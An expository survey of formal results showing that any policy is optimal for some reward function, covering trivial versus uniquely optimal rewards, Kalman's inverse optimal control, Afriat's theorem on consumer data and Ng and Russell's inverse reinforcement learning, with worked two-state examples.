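# Formal constructions that make every policy optimal for some reward function

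## Policies, reward functions and what "optimal" means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where a reward is a number attached to what happens. Theorists usually start with a reward function and ask which behaviour maximises it. Some constructions instead start with a behaviour and define a reward function to suit it. These constructions support the claim that every behaviour maximises some reward function.

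The claim matters because researchers often describe a trained system as maximising some reward, and then draw conclusions about what the system will do next. If every behaviour maximises some reward, the description rules nothing out. It fits a chess program that resigns on the first move as well as it fits one that plays to win. A prediction requires further information, such as which reward the system maximises or what that reward may depend on.

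Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, argues that prediction is useful because the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Knowing how developers trained a system does not settle what its goal is. According to Levine, a system trained on a reward often fails to adopt that reward as its goal, especially when the conditions of use differ from those of training. Observing its behaviour may not reveal the goal either, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions for identifying a goal through behavioural experiments: full observability, an agent that maximises its utility optimally, perfect generalisation to new environments, and an observer free to design the environments. Language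 model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

The claim is easy to confuse with the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis". *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes the hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a received number. That hypothesis is about goals and may be false, whereas the constructions concern behaviour and can be proved, though the proofs need different assumptions.

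### Environments, policies and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an environment in which an agent acts step by step. It consists of sets of states and actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Textbooks usually include the reward function in the MDP, but keeping the two separate, as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* does (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), is more convenient when the question is which reward to add.

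A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a random policy gives each action a probability. Both depend only on the current state. A history-dependent policy can depend on the history, the full sequence of observations and actions so far. "Turn left, unless you turned left last time" is such a policy if the state does not record the last turn. Levine writes a history-dependent policy as π(a | h), the probability of action a after history h, and allows for an agent that sees only noisy observations of the state.

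The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of later rewards. If the rewards along one run are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return of the run is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a policy, J(π), is its expected return, averaged over the starting state and any randomness in the environment or the policy. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

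A policy's value can also be calculated from its visit counts, which are the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The counts depend only on the policy and the environment, and value is linear in them. Skalse and colleagues base most of their proofs on this fact.

### What a reward may depend on

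The narrowest kind of reward function depends only on the state. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses this kind, with a reward that is a list of one number per state. (Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal or nearly so.) A wider kind depends on the state and the action, and a wider one still on the state, the action and the next state. Researchers call all three Markov rewards. The widest kind assigns a number to a whole history. Levine's utility function extends this to complete trajectories, including states that the agent never sees.

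Letting the reward depend on the action matters much more than letting it depend on the next state. Within one fixed environment, averaging the reward over the possible next states gives a reward on state and action under which every policy keeps its value. This equivalence holds only as long as the transition probabilities stay the same. A reward on states alone can favour an action only through the states it leads to, whereas a reward that depends on the action can favour it regardless of what follows.

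Rewards defined over whole histories give still more freedom, since they can depend on everything the agent did and in what order. Abel and colleagues exclude such rewards for unrelated reasons. Economics, psychology and biology treat reward as the immediate worth of a state of affairs; the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that learning from them is hard; and Markov rewards are standard in the field.

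Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of "7" has meaning only through the preferences over behaviour that it gives rise to. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change those preferences.

### Four policies in a two-state environment

Skalse and colleagues describe an environment small enough for a reader to check every value by hand. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. Action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 leads to state 1, with certainty and from either state. The agent starts in each state with probability 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.5. A deterministic policy picks one of two actions in each of two states, so there are four of them:

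- "go to 0" always takes action 0;
- "go to 1" always takes action 1;
- "stay" takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1;
- "swap" takes action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1.

Suppose the reward is 1 at every step the agent is in state 1, including the first, and 0 in state 0. Under "go to 1", an agent that starts in state 1 receives 1 at every step, which is worth 2. An agent that starts in state 0 misses the first reward and gets 1, so the average is 1.5. Under "go to 0", the agent receives a single reward of 1 if it starts in state 1 and nothing otherwise, so the average is 0.5. "Stay" yields 2 from state 1 and 0 from state 0, an average of 1. Under "swap", the agent receives a reward every second step, which yields 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 from state 1 and half as much, 2/3, from state 0. The average is again 1. A random policy that tosses a fair coin at each step also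 has an average value of 1, because the agent is in state 1 with probability 1/2 at every step.

"Go to 1" is therefore optimal, even among randomized and history-dependent policies, because no policy controls the starting state and "go to 1" is in the rewarded state at every later step.

### Optimal, uniquely optimal and trivial

A policy is optimal for a reward function if no policy has a higher value. It is uniquely optimal if every other policy has a strictly lower value. A reward function is trivial if all policies have the same value. Skalse and colleagues use the term this way, as do Skalse and Abate (2024) in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Under a trivial reward, every policy is optimal and none is uniquely optimal. Most confusion about the general claim comes from using these terms interchangeably, and four rewards in the two-state environment are enough to show how they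 differ.

| Policy | State 1 pays 1 | Action 1 in state 0 costs 1 | Every step pays 1 | State 1 pays 2, action 1 costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| go to 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| stay | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| swap | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The reward for being in state 1 makes "go to 1" uniquely optimal. The penalty for taking action 1 in state 0 is not trivial, since it separates good policies from bad ones, but "go to 0" and "stay" are both optimal under it. So is any policy that takes action 0 in state 0 and picks at random in state 1. A constant reward is trivial because every policy earns the same return.

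The last column shows that a reward can vary a good deal and still be trivial. Each time the agent takes action 1, it receives a reward of −1. One step later it receives 2 for being in state 1, which is worth 1 at the time of the action, so the two cancel. The only reward left is the 2 for starting in state 1, which the agent receives with probability 0.5 whatever it does. Finding out whether a reward is trivial therefore requires comparing the values of policies, not just looking at the rewards.

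A policy can be uniquely optimal for more than one reward function. "Go to 1" is uniquely optimal if state 1 gives a reward of 1, and also if action 1 gives a reward of 1 in either state. If the environment changed so that action 1 led to state 0, opposite behaviour would be optimal under the two rewards. Amin and Singh distinguish this kind of ambiguity, where an observer of one environment cannot tell two substantially different rewards apart, from two kinds they regard as superficial. These are a change of units, as between dollars and cents, and a constant reward, which makes all behaviours optimal and so fits whatever the observer sees.

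Whether a policy can be uniquely optimal depends partly on how optimality is defined. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) characterises an optimal policy as one that takes only optimal actions in every state, so several policies are optimal wherever actions tie. Value as defined above is an average from the start, so it does not depend on what a policy would do in a state it never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) contains a counterexample in which two policies differ only in a state that neither visits, and no Markov reward can give one a higher value than the other. The same would happen in the two-state environment if the agent always started in state 0. "Go to 0" and "stay" would both remain there forever and differ only in their unused instructions for state 1, so neither could be uniquely optimal under any Markov reward.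 The random start removes this difficulty because it gives every policy some chance of being in each state. It does not remove the difficulty for history-dependent policies, because instructions for histories that a policy never brings about make no difference to its value. For these policies, uniqueness has to mean uniqueness of what the agent actually does.

### How much the claim amounts to

In a finite MDP, every reward function has at least one optimal policy. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) relies on this textbook result. The converse claim is that every policy is optimal for at least one reward function. A trivial reward is enough to satisfy this claim, so the result gives no information about the policy. Making a policy uniquely optimal requires a reward that ranks it above every other policy, which is harder and not always possible.

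Even the stronger version determines only which policy ranks first. Skalse and Abate consider defining a task as a desired policy, which a reward expresses if the policy is optimal under it, perhaps uniquely. Some reward then expresses any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, and they call the problem "rather trivial" on that reading. They prefer to define a task as an ordering of all policies from worst to best, because learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in complex environments, and it matters how the reward ranks the policies they do find. Abel and colleagues make a similar point using a grid world with a goal square and a fire. Specifying the best route to the goal doesn't determine whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

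The two-state environment shows how much is missing. Its four deterministic policies can stand in 24 strict orders, and Skalse and colleagues find that only 12 of them arise from any reward function. The visit counts explain the shortfall. Whatever the reward on states and actions, the values obey

J(go to 0) + J(go to 1) = 1.5 × J(stay) + 0.5 × J(swap).

Both sides are weighted sums with total weight 2, so "stay" and "swap" cannot both rank above the other two policies or both rank below them. This rules out eight orders, and the unequal weights rule out four more. A designer can choose a reward function that puts any one of the four policies first, but cannot order the other three arbitrarily.

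The difference between "optimal" and "uniquely optimal" has also come up in a dispute about measurement. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a system by how much better than chance one can predict its decisions by assuming it is optimising a given utility function. In their example, a mouse stands between two places, one of which holds cheese. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2, the maximum for one choice between two options), one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. They prove that a uniquely optimal policy reaches the maximum, as does a uniquely worst one, and that the score is 0 when the system's decisions cannot affect the utility.

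Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the definition lets in too much. If the cheese is removed, the utility becomes trivial and every strategy is optimal, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. But every strategy then scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote and reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. They are equal, but a score of 0 means that the hypothesis has predicted nothing. The objection does succeed against anyone who treats optimality alone as enough to establish a goal.

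A constant reward makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes for the reward that is zero everywhere. An action-matching reward gives a positive reward for each action a given policy would take, or penalizes every other action. If that policy is deterministic and reaches every state, it is the only optimal policy.

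## Earlier versions in control theory and economics, 1964 to 1982

Constant rewards have an older counterpart in economics, and action-matching rewards have one in control theory. Scholars in each field also found restrictions on the objective under which some behaviour is not optimal for any permitted objective. Control engineers usually write the objective as a cost to minimise, which is a reward with its sign reversed, while economists write it as a utility to maximise.

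### Kalman's inverse problem

A control engineer designs a rule that steers a physical system, such as an aircraft, using measurements of its state. Engineers call this rule a control law, and in the terms used so far it is a policy. In the early 1960s they could compute the control law that minimised a given cost, but they had no good way to choose the cost. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) describe designers who tried one cost after another until they liked the result, and suggest starting instead with a control law and looking for the costs that it minimises.

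In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Kalaba and Bellman (1963) asked which criteria lead to a given optimal policy. A year later, Kalman's *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964) gave a full answer for one class of systems. He assumed that the plant and the control law are linear and do not change over time, that the controller can measure every state variable, that there is a single control variable, and that the cost is quadratic with constant coefficients. He hoped to find properties that all optimal control laws share, and perhaps to pick out the laws that are "optimal in any sense" (quoted in Obermayer and Muckler).

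That hope depends on some laws failing the test. Obermayer and Muckler point out that without restrictions, no law would fail, because for any control system, even an unstable one whose errors keep growing, one can define a loss function that makes it optimal.

### A plant with one state variable

The smallest case already contains a control law that works and yet fails the test. Let x be the deviation from a target and u the control, with

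dx/dt = ax + bu and u = −kx.

The number a is the rate at which the deviation grows without control, b > 0 is the strength of the control, and the gain k sets how strongly the controller reacts. Under this rule dx/dt = (a − bk)x, so the deviation dies away if bk is larger than a. The quantity to minimize is the integral over all future time of qx² + ru², where q is the weight on deviation and r > 0 is the weight on control.

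To find the q that makes the rule optimal, consider the quantity px² for some constant p. On any run that begins at x₀ and ends at the target, px² falls by px₀² in total, whatever the controller does in between. The rate of change of px² is 2px(ax + bu), so

∫(qx² + ru²)dt = px₀² + ∫[qx² + ru² + 2px(ax + bu)]dt.

Now set p = rk/b and complete the square. The bracket becomes

r(u + kx)² + (q + 2ark/b − rk²)x².

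If q = rk(k − 2a/b), the second term vanishes and the total cost is px₀² + r∫(u + kx)²dt. The term px₀² depends only on the starting point, and the integral term is never negative and is zero only if the controller follows u = −kx throughout. The rule is therefore uniquely optimal among all controls that bring the plant back to its target.

No other value of q makes the gain k optimal. The cost of using gain k from x₀ is x₀²(q + rk²)/(2(bk − a)), and setting its derivative with respect to k to zero gives the same formula for q.

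When a = b = r = 1, the deviation grows exponentially without control, any gain k above 1 stabilises the plant, and the formula becomes q = k(k − 2). The table gives three gains for a run starting at x₀ = 1.

| Gain k | ∫x²dt | ∫u²dt | q required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |

A gain of 1.5 stabilises the plant but requires a negative q, which would reward the controller for missing the target. Changing r only multiplies q by a positive number, so q stays negative. As the two middle columns show, a gain of 1.5 leaves more deviation than a gain of 2 and also uses more control, because the gentler correction has to go on for longer. No cost function with a positive weight on control and a weight of zero or more on deviation could therefore make it optimal.

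Even with q = −0.75, the rule is optimal only if the plant must return to its target. Otherwise, doing nothing would let the deviation grow and lower the cost without limit.

Kalman stated the general test in terms of a quantity called the return difference, which measures how far feedback reduces the effect of variations in the components. A stable control law is optimal if and only if the size of its return difference is at least one at every frequency. In the example, the square of that size at frequency ω is

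(ω² + (k − 1)²)/(ω² + 1),

which is at least one for every ω exactly when a stabilising gain is 2 or more. At a gain of 1.5 the return difference is 0.5 for very slow signals, so the feedback doubles the effect of a small fault in a component. At a gain of 3 it halves the effect. In this class of systems, then, calling a control law optimal implies something that an engineer can measure without knowing the cost.

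### Negative weights in models of human operators

Obermayer and Muckler wanted to know what people optimise when they steer by hand. They took published mathematical models of human operators tracking a signal on a display, assumed that the operators were performing optimally, and computed the costs. In the simplest model they ignored the operator's reaction delay, set the price of control to 1 and obtained

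Q = K(K + 2a),

where Q is the price of deviation and K is the gain. Here the plant is stable by itself, and they write its coefficient as −a, which accounts for the plus sign. When K is large, a constant Q implies a roughly constant product of gain and bandwidth, and experimenters had reported such a constant product in 1959.

This agreement gives some information about which cost would fit, but it is poor evidence that operators optimise. When K and a are both positive, Q is positive for every gain, so the simplest model could not have failed to fit.

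Many of the models with two or three state variables failed. The third weight was negative in all eight sets of tracking data from one experimenter. Obermayer and Muckler considered that the operators might not have been optimal, that they might have minimised something other than a quadratic cost, such as the absolute error, or that the fitted models might have left out a quantity to which the operators responded. For one model, Obermayer and Muckler added such a quantity and adjusted its weight in the control law until they obtained an acceptable cost.

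That repair shows how easily an analyst can protect the assumption of optimality, although the data, generally from one subject per condition, were too thin to settle the matter anyway. The difficulty was partly mathematical, because a control law gives too few equations to determine every coefficient of the cost. The researchers therefore set the coefficients on products of different state variables to zero. If a weight comes out negative under that assumption, another quadratic cost might still fit.

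### A cost that contains the control law

Suppose the cost at each moment is (u + kx)². It is zero when u = −kx and positive otherwise, so this control law is uniquely optimal for any values of k, a and b. With k = 0 and a = 1, the controller does nothing while the deviation grows forever, and this is optimal because the cost reduces to u². This cost is a continuous-time version of an action-matching reward, with a penalty that grows with the distance from the prescribed action.

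The cost (u + kx)² expands to u² + 2kxu + k²x². The middle term, a product of state and control, does not appear in the cost qx² + ru². Kreindler and Jameson (1972) prove that if the cost may include such a cross term, every linear system with nondynamic feedback (where the control depends only on the present state) is optimal for some quadratic cost.

Kreindler and Jameson extend the result to controllers with memory by letting the cost include derivatives of the control. A simple example is a controller that adjusts its output according to du/dt = −cu − x, so that the output reflects past deviations as well as the present one. For a given starting output, the cost (du/dt + cu + x)² is zero exactly when the controller follows this equation, so the cost again restates the rule. Their theorem also covers controllers that respond to outside signals, provided they are linear, finite-dimensional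 and sufficiently smooth.

Banning the cross term is not enough to give the claim content, because an analyst can remove the term and compensate by changing q. The calculation for the one-variable plant showed that the totals of r(u + kx)² and qx² + ru² over a run that ends at the target differ only by an amount that depends on the start. For a gain of 1.5, the change turns (u + 1.5x)² into u² − 0.75x², which ranks all such runs in the same order. Only the further requirement that q be zero or more excludes the rule.

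Finding the costs within the restricted class remained a research problem. Fujii and Narazaki (1982), in *A complete solution to the inverse problem of optimal control*, added a geometric condition to the return difference test and gave a procedure for finding every quadratic cost that a given feedback law minimises. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, developed methods for recovering the weight on control as well as the weights on deviation, both during the run and at its end. Earlier studies had mostly taken the control weight as given, which was convenient because, as the one-variable example shows, the gain determines only the ratio of q to r.

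### Purchases that no utility function explains

Economists also start from behaviour when they ask whether a consumer's purchases at various prices maximise a utility function, which assigns a number to each bundle of goods. If any utility function is allowed, the answer is always yes, because a constant function makes every affordable bundle equally good. Similarly, in the later field of inverse reinforcement learning, a zero reward makes every policy optimal.

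The remedy is to assume that the consumer always wants something more. The weakest useful version of this assumption is local non-satiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that the consumer prefers. Such a consumer spends the whole budget, so two purchases can be enough to refute the theory.

Suppose there are two goods. At prices (2, 1), a shopper buys two units of the first good and none of the second, written (2, 0), and spends 4. The bundle (0, 2) would have cost only 2, so the shopper could also have afforded a slightly better bundle near it. Therefore (2, 0) must have higher utility than (0, 2). Later the prices are (1, 2) and the shopper buys (0, 2), again for 4. Now (2, 0) would have cost only 2, so by the same argument (0, 2) must have higher utility than (2, 0). No locally non-satiated utility function satisfies both conditions.

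Afriat (1964) studied when a consumer's purchases can be explained by a utility function in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a discussion paper that shares its title with his 1967 article. Under his theorem, a finite set of purchases maximises some locally non-satiated utility function if and only if the data contain no cycle of chosen bundles in which each costs at least as much as the next, at the prices when it was chosen, and at least one costs strictly more.

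An equivalent condition shows where the constant utility drops out. Give each purchase i a utility level φᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, which stands for the value of an extra unit of money. The data pass if one can choose these numbers so that, for every pair of purchases,

φⱼ ≤ φᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of bundle j at prices i − amount spent on bundle i).

For the shopper above, both differences are 2 − 4 = −2. The inequalities are therefore φ₂ ≤ φ₁ − 2λ₁ and φ₁ ≤ φ₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible for positive λ. If λ could be zero, equal utility levels would satisfy both inequalities, but a zero λ would mean that money is worthless to the shopper.

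Any solution to the inequalities also gives a utility function. Suppose the shopper had instead bought (0, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 0) at prices (1, 2). Each bundle would have cost 8 at the other prices, twice the budget of 4. Setting both φ to 0 and both λ to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and the utility of x units of the first good and y of the second is then the smaller of 2x + y − 4 and x + 2y − 4. No bundle within the first budget has utility above 0. Both (0, 4) and (1, 2) cost 4 at the first prices and have utility 0, so buying (0, 4) is optimal but not uniquely optimal.

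Hal Varian published an algorithmic proof of the theorem in 1982. *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, by Polisson and Renou, gives a shorter proof and emphasizes that if any locally non-satiated utility function explains a finite set of purchases, then so does one that is continuous, concave and strictly increasing in every good. (A utility function is concave if a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the corresponding average of their utilities.) Given local non-satiation, no finite set of purchases can refute these extra assumptions, and concavity becomes testable only with infinitely many observations.

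### Where the restrictions come from

In both fields, the choice of allowed objectives determines whether one can refute the claim that behaviour is optimal for some objective. A restriction has to exclude the objectives that make the claim irrefutable, and how much behaviour it rules out can depend on the environment. For example, requiring q ≥ 0 rules out some stabilising gains on an unstable plant, but on a stable plant with one state variable it allows every positive gain.

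Behaviour alone does not justify the restriction. Obermayer and Muckler chose their restriction to exclude definitions of optimality that all control engineers would consider undesirable or impractical, and non-satiation is an assumption about what people want. When behaviour fails the test, the analyst can either conclude that the agent was not optimising or drop the restriction.

The same choice arises for the shopper's purchases, because the refutation assumes that one utility function applies on both occasions. If tastes may change, utility could be 3x + y on the first occasion and x + 3y on the second. At prices (2, 1) with 4 to spend, (2, 0) yields 6 and every other affordable bundle yields less. At prices (1, 2) with the same budget, (0, 2) yields 6 and every other affordable bundle yields less. Both purchases are then uniquely optimal, and the shopper prefers more of either good on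 each occasion.

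## Inverse reinforcement learning and the zero reward, 1998 to 2008

Russell (1998) brought the inverse problem into machine learning with the three-page *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Russell's task is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell with observing that this task has no single answer, even for an observer with perfect information about the optimal behaviour.

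Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. They had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill by demonstration (apprenticeship learning) and finding out what a natural system such as an animal optimises. For both uses, a reward seemed better than a record of the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. The zero reward makes every policy optimal, so it does not define a task.

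### The condition on the reward

In their basic case, Ng and Russell assume a finite MDP, a reward that depends only on the state, and a deterministic policy that the observer knows in every state. Because action names are arbitrary, one can relabel the actions in each state so that the policy always takes action a₁.

Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities for action a, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. Let R be the list of rewards and V the list of the policy's values from each starting state. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, go through the derivation. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next:

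V = R + γP_a₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse exists because γ is below 1.

By a textbook result, a policy is optimal from every state exactly when no one-step deviation pays. Suppose the agent takes some other action a in state s and then goes back to the policy. It gets R(s) plus γ times the entry of P_aV for that state. If it had taken a₁, it would have got R(s) plus γ times the entry of P_a₁V. The term R(s) is the same in both because the reward does not depend on the action, so it cancels, and a positive γ then divides out. What remains is P_a₁V ≥ P_aV in every state. Substituting the formula for V gives the condition:

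(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁.

Each step is reversible, so the policy is optimal if and only if the reward satisfies these inequalities. If all of them are strict, the policy is uniquely optimal, and *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the converse holds. Fischer claims that the weak inequalities imply uniqueness, which cannot be right, because the zero reward satisfies them and makes every policy optimal.

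### Constant rewards and the half-plane

Constant rewards, including zero, trivially satisfy the condition for every policy. If R equals c in every state, then V equals c/(1 − γ) in every state. Each row of a transition table sums to 1, so P_a₁V and P_aV are equal and the left-hand side is 0. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) calls the zero reward degenerate for this reason and of no practical use.

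In the two-state environment, let the reward be x in state 0 and y in state 1, and take the policy "go to 1". From state 1 the agent collects y forever, which is worth 2y at a discount factor of 0.5. From state 0 it collects x once and then y forever, which is worth x + y. The other action leads to state 0 instead of state 1, so in both states the condition is 2y ≥ x + y, or

y ≥ x.

On a graph with x and y as axes, the rewards that fit form a half-plane, and its edge, the line x = y, is the set of constant rewards. On the edge "go to 1" is merely optimal, while everywhere else in the half-plane it is uniquely optimal. (For "stay" the same calculation requires both x ≥ y and y ≥ x, so only constant state rewards explain it.)

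The rewards inside the half-plane all rank policies in the same way, because one can turn the reward (0, 1) into any of them by multiplying it by y − x and adding x. This stops being true with a third state. Suppose action 2 leads to a new state 2 with reward z, and the agent still always goes to state 1. The condition becomes y ≥ x and y ≥ z. One cannot tell from the behaviour whether state 0 is better than state 2, which an engineer would need to know if state 1 became unreachable.

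Ng and Russell use "degeneracy" to mean that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions. Excluding constant reward functions removes only a small part of this set.

### A linear programme that picks one reward

Ng and Russell's remedy is to choose the reward that does most to set the observed policy apart from its rivals. In each state they take the gap between a₁ and the next-best action, and they add up these gaps. From the total they subtract a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, because they prefer simple rewards. The Gradient notes that this kind of penalty favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. The full problem is to maximise

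Σₛ min over a ≠ a₁ of [(P_a₁(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

where P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s, subject to the optimality condition and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state. Without the bound, and with a small λ, one could raise the objective forever by doubling the rewards. After a standard rewriting of the minimum and the absolute values, this is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

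For "go to 1" in the two-state environment, the gap is y − x in each state, so with R_max = 1 the objective is

2(y − x) − λ(|x| + |y|).

When x ≤ 0 ≤ y, this equals (2 − λ)(y − x), and rewards with x and y on the same side of zero never do better. If λ is below 2, the best choice is x = −1 and y = 1, which makes y − x as large as the bound allows. If λ is above 2, the best choice is x = y = 0, which is the zero reward that the method was meant to avoid.

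According to Fischer, Ng and Russell show that such a threshold exists in general and suggest setting λ just below it, which should give the "simplest" reward that is not zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for the threshold, which gives 2 in this example. In practice they find it by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

The suggestion does not help in the two-state example, because the answer at λ = 1.99 is the same as at λ = 0. The simpler reward (0, 1) is optimal only at λ = 2, where it ties with other rewards. With three states, the objective is 3(y − max(x, z)) − λ(|x| + |y| + |z|), and the suggestion works as intended.

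| λ | Two states: (x, y) | Three states: (x, y, z) |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.5 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| between 1.5 and 2 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| between 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| above 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Just below its threshold of 3, the three-state programme returns a reward that is positive only in state 1. Every row of the table gives states 0 and 2 the same reward because of the criterion, although the behaviour is equally consistent with one being far better than the other. The bounds also affect the result. Zhu and colleagues let the analyst require non-negative rewards when there is prior reason to, which changes the two-state answer for λ below 2 from (−1, 1) to (0, 1).

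Komanduru and Honorio say that Ng and Russell chose the margin and the penalty to get a unique solution. Their own method requires a gap of at least 1 for every alternative action in every state and then minimises the sum of the absolute rewards. This excludes the zero reward, but in the two-state example all rewards from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) with y − x = 1 tie. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) proposes maximising the gap between the expert and one policy known to be worse, such as acting at random. The recovered reward then depends on which worse policy the analyst supplies. In the three-state example, comparing the expert with "always go to 0" would leave z free to take any value within the bounds, because both policies visit state 2 equally often.

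### The same programme with rewards on actions

The restriction to state-only rewards, rather than a wide margin, excludes action-matching rewards. Zhu and colleagues remark that the formulation readily extends to rewards on states and actions. With that extension, the immediate rewards no longer cancel in the derivation, so the gap in each state includes the difference between them.

Consider "stay" again, which no state-only reward singles out. Let p and q be the rewards for staying in states 0 and 1, and u and v the rewards for leaving them. Staying in state 0 forever is worth 2p, while leaving once and then staying in state 1 is worth u + q, so the gap in state 0 is 2p − q − u. In state 1 it is 2q − p − v. The total is

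p + q − u − v.

With rewards bounded by 1, this total is largest only at p = q = 1 and u = v = −1. The margin criterion therefore selects the reward that gives 1 for each action the policy "stay" takes and −1 for every other action. The penalty does not change this choice when λ is below 1, and when λ is above 1 the criterion selects the zero reward again. A large margin is thus not evidence that a reward captures anything beyond the policy itself.

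### Tests of the method

Researchers usually test these methods by choosing a reward, computing the optimal policy, and checking whether the method recovers something close to the original reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5's public re-implementation of Ng and Russell's tests, describes the first test. An agent starts in the lower-left square of a 5 × 5 grid and has to reach the upper-right square, where the run ends. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Shaz-5 trained an agent on this task and obtained a reward close to the true one from its policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Science, shows solutions for a grid world with the same goal and noise at λ = 0 and λ = 1.05. The Gradient reproduces a figure from the original paper and notes that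 the estimated reward becomes simpler as λ rises.

The other main test problem was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Position and speed vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states, too many to list in a table of rewards. Fischer explains that Ng and Russell handled such cases by writing the reward as a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state, with each weight between −1 and 1, and imposing the optimality condition only on a finite sample of states. The zero reward may be the only one in this restricted family that satisfies the condition, so they allowed violations but counted them double in the objective, a factor they chose by rule of thumb.

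Another algorithm handles the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of recorded runs. It starts with a comparison policy and estimates the value of both that policy and the expert's from runs. It then chooses reward weights that favour the expert as much as possible, again counting shortfalls double. It computes the best policy for the resulting reward, adds it to the comparison set and repeats until the observer is satisfied with the reward.

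Zhu and colleagues ran the linear programme on a larger grid, 16 × 16, with five actions and a 10% chance of a random move. They set λ = 2 and the bound at 100. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 would mean the same pattern up to scale and a random reward should score about 0. The best actions under the two rewards agreed in 94% of states. The constraints force the original policy to be optimal under the recovered reward, so the other 6% are probably states where that reward leaves two or more actions tied. The similarity of 0.85 shows that the criterion suited this particular reward. The programme would have returned the same answer for other true rewards that yield the same policy, and those would have scored worse.

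Their other experiment shows how a changing reward can lead to the zero reward. In a 48 × 48 grid, an expert chases a single rewarded square that jumps to a random place each time the expert reaches it. Over a whole run, the expert heads in different directions from the same square, so no interesting fixed reward makes all of its moves optimal. Zhu and colleagues warn that the programme is then likely to return zero, which is useless. They split a run of 2,022 actions at the 48 points where the reward moved and fitted a separate reward to each piece. The estimated locations matched the true ones exactly, and the predicted actions matched 94% of the expert's.

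This is the same fix as letting the shopper's tastes change between purchases. It worked here because the experimenters knew when the reward had changed. An analyst free to choose when and how often the reward changed could explain any sequence of moves by giving each move its own reward.

### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng largely gave up on identifying the reward. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as which lane a car is in, with unknown weights w. The value of a policy is then w · μ, where μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. These totals, called feature expectations, are visit counts for features rather than states.

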